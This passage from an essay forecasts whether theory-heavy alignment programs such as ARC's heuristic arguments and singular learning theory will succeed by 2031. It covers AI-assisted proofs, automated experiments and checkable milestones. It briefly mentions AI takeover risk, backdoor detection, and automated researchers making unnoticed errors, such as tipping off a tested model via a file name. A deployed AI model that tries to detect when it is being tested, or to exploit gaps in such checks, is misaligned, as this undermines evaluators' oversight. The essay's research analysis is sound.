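Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is tractable. If we assume probabilities of 90% and 45%, the chance that both are true is about 40%. A forecast of 10% then requires about a one in four chance that everything else works out, including meeting the deadline. That could be optimistic, since Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, expects the step from random networks to trained ones to be much harder than ARC's work so far.

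Christiano knows ARC's unpublished results and where its researchers are stuck, which outsiders don't. Christiano also has a stake in the forecast, since the same post advertises jobs at ARC and argues that the safety community undervalues this kind of work. But 10% is a low estimate for someone who is recruiting, and Christiano adds that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. It seems fair to treat the forecast as one well-informed opinion and average it with others, including those of sceptics such as Matolcsi.

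It also concerns a different outcome from the 15% base rate. Christiano's goals are much more demanding than the event defined above, which could occur if ARC produced a single useful estimate of one kind of rare failure. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, and considers this an exceptional opportunity compared with most alternatives.

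An early sign of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) prospects will be whether it can explain very small trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. One of them has 432 weights and picks out the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC's researchers partly understand 5 of its 16 neurons. They have built a larger network by hand that reaches 99%, but they can't estimate the original's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by sampling. They would consider doing so a major breakthrough.

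A commenter on *Returning to ARC* says they have already calculated this network's accuracy from its weights. However, the code is private, and the result matches a sampled figure to six decimal places. That would be surprising if the calculation didn't use the same samples, because sampling introduces error.

### What AI changes

When the older programs began, people had to write every proof and run every experiment. In 2026 AI disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how many pairs of points in a set of a given size on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Resolution's founders see this as a sign that AI may now be able to automate some alignment research.

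AI has also started to prove results that the formal programs need, such as Lorell's theorem about natural latents and Hironaka's 1964 theorem, which mathematicians use to calculate exact learning coefficients. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how Resolution had AI agents write a computer-checkable proof of Hironaka's theorem. A researcher worked with agents on a 112-page plan, then let one agent direct the others. The job took about a week, cost roughly $135,000 and produced 600,000 lines of Lean. Resolution has already used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory.

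Experiments have become easier to run too. Anthropic had AI systems look for ways to fix ten well-understood alignment failures. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced people, who had up to eight hours. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the target model. This makes things harder for the theorists, because a developer who can get a practical fix this way may not wait for a theory.

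Resolution's founders see cheap experiments as a reason to want more theory. AI can produce far more research than people can check, and a theory gives them a second way to reject false results. Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true, and an experiment passes 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. Only a third of the claims that pass are true. If a theoretical check has the same pass rates and its mistakes are independent of the experiment's, 69% of the claims that pass both are true. But if half of the false claims that passed the experiment rest on an assumption that the theory shares, those claims will pass the second check too, and only 43% of the claims that pass both will be true.

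In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about work that people can check with experiments or formal methods. People can judge what he calls conceptual research only by thinking and arguing, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. A theorem is easy to check, but Carlsmith counts formalizing the concepts behind it as conceptual work. His examples of conceptual work include the founding paper on debate, which researchers could test properly only years later. He hopes automated experiments will eventually improve how people judge conceptual work too.

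Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more worried, even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. Proving a theorem has a clear standard of success, but deciding what the theorem implies about a new model doesn't. If developers train these AIs to win human approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people don't notice. The mistakes may also be strange. For example, an AI might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py".

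Bowkis and colleagues also warn against counting related results as independent evidence. Suppose ten papers each indicate that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance of all ten being wrong would be about one in ten million. But if they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance of all ten being wrong could be 5%. Debate doesn't yet have a good way to combine evidence like this. Irving and Jacob Pfau, two of Resolution's founders, co-wrote the paper, so they are aware of the problem.

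### Cheap proofs and hard definitions

Making proofs easier to produce helps most when a program already has a precise problem to solve. Singular learning theory needs a theorem that connects its Bayesian results to ordinary training, and infra-Bayesianism needs efficient algorithms with low regret. Mathematicians can already state versions of both problems, so an AI prover could start on them now.

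Until someone defines "mechanistic", an AI prover could satisfy ARC's matching sampling principle with an ordinary sampler. Guaranteed-safe AI similarly lacks a usable definition of harm, and infra-Bayesianism lacks a good account of irreversible actions.

Even a perfect estimator would need well-chosen questions. Christiano explains in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that ARC's methods would never report that a model is trying to take over. A user would have to ask something like how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong. Another commenter doubts that any formal question can capture what people want. For example, deciding whether an employee followed a manager's intentions may require knowing the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken and how the work affected others.

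Faster proofs may make definitions easier to find as well. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers, treats precise definitions as a central part of its work. In cryptography, researchers develop definitions and methods together. They may learn from a new method which concept they need, or from an impossibility proof that they have posed the problem badly. With an AI prover, they could find such faults in days instead of months.

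Easier theorem proving probably helps the theory-heavy programs on balance, but by less than the headlines about mathematics suggest. It also makes a long list of theorems weaker evidence of progress, because any program can now produce one.

### Less time, and a different kind of demand

Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and expects that in that case people could delay dangerous AI for months or years, not decades. Time may therefore be short, which is a reason both to start work on ambitious theory now and to doubt that it will be ready.

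Experts disagree about how hard the remaining problem is. In a public debate in August 2026, Yudkowsky said that current institutions probably can't align superintelligence, and Irving strongly disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). If Yudkowsky is right, all five programs could fail for the same reason.

Developers' needs are changing too. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding neural networks, but now gives more attention to work likely to help within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less, which creates demand for tools for examining a network's internals. The backdoor detector based on singular learning theory could help meet that demand soon, but a general theory of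 agents probably couldn't.

### The numbers together

The adjustments below are assumptions. They all start from the 15% base rate and apply to its odds.

| Program | Adjustment for traits | Adjustment for present conditions | Chance by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | × 1.2 | × 1.5 | 24% |
| Guaranteed-safe AI, 2026 programme | × 1.2 | none | 17% |
| Heuristic arguments | none | none | 15% |
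| Natural latents | ÷ 1.2 | ÷ 1.5 | 9% |
| Infra-Bayesianism | ÷ 1.2 | ÷ 1.5 | 9% |
| Guaranteed-safe AI, 2024 proposal | ÷ 1.2 | ÷ 2 | 7% |

The forecast for singular learning theory goes up because it has money, tools that already work on real models, and developers who want such tools. For heuristic arguments, AI's help with the mathematics roughly offsets the lack of time. Natural latents and infra-Bayesianism are further from any application, and their founders discourage quick applications. The 2024 proposal has lost ARIA's support for its main demonstrations. AI makes the 2026 programme's proofs much easier to produce, but many of its possible successes in cybersecurity wouldn't count as the event being forecast.

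The base rate matters more than any of these adjustments. If it were 6%, the forecast for singular learning theory would be about 10%. The adjustments for present conditions are also guesses, and nobody has tested whether people can make them well.

### Milestones to check

An outcome in 2031 comes too late to guide next year's grants, so funders need earlier signs. Suppose ARC has a 50% chance of reaching its first milestone if its program will eventually succeed, and a 10% chance if it won't. Reaching the milestone should then raise the forecast of success from 15% to about 47%, and missing it should lower the forecast to about 9%.

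AIcrowd stopped accepting entries for Phase 2 of ARC's contest on 17 October 2026, but the results will say little about this because the networks have random weights. The milestones below would be more informative:

- Heuristic arguments, by 31 August 2027: someone publishes a mechanistic method that estimates the accuracy of the 432-weight AlgZoo network at least as efficiently as sampling. It must do so on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, since a single estimate could be close by luck. The date is a year after Christiano's forecast.
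- Singular learning theory, by 31 December 2027: researchers outside Resolution use susceptibilities to predict how new data weights will change a publicly released model with at least 9 billion weights. They publish the prediction and the sampler's settings before retraining, and the model changes as predicted on a benchmark they didn't use to choose the settings.
- Natural latents, by 31 December 2027: researchers measure the mediation and redundancy errors of a variable inside one trained network, and check whether a second network's variables determine it. They state beforehand how many bits of error would count as failure.
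- Guaranteed-safe AI, by 31 December 2027: ARIA publishes the results of a Red Team attack on verified software that runs AI models, and the attackers find no fault of a kind that the proof was supposed to rule out.
- Infra-Bayesianism, by 31 December 2028: an infra-Bayesian agent that uses a neural network beats both Bayesian and standard robust agents in a world that none of their hypotheses fully describes. The code is public, and a group without ties to Kosoy repeats the result.
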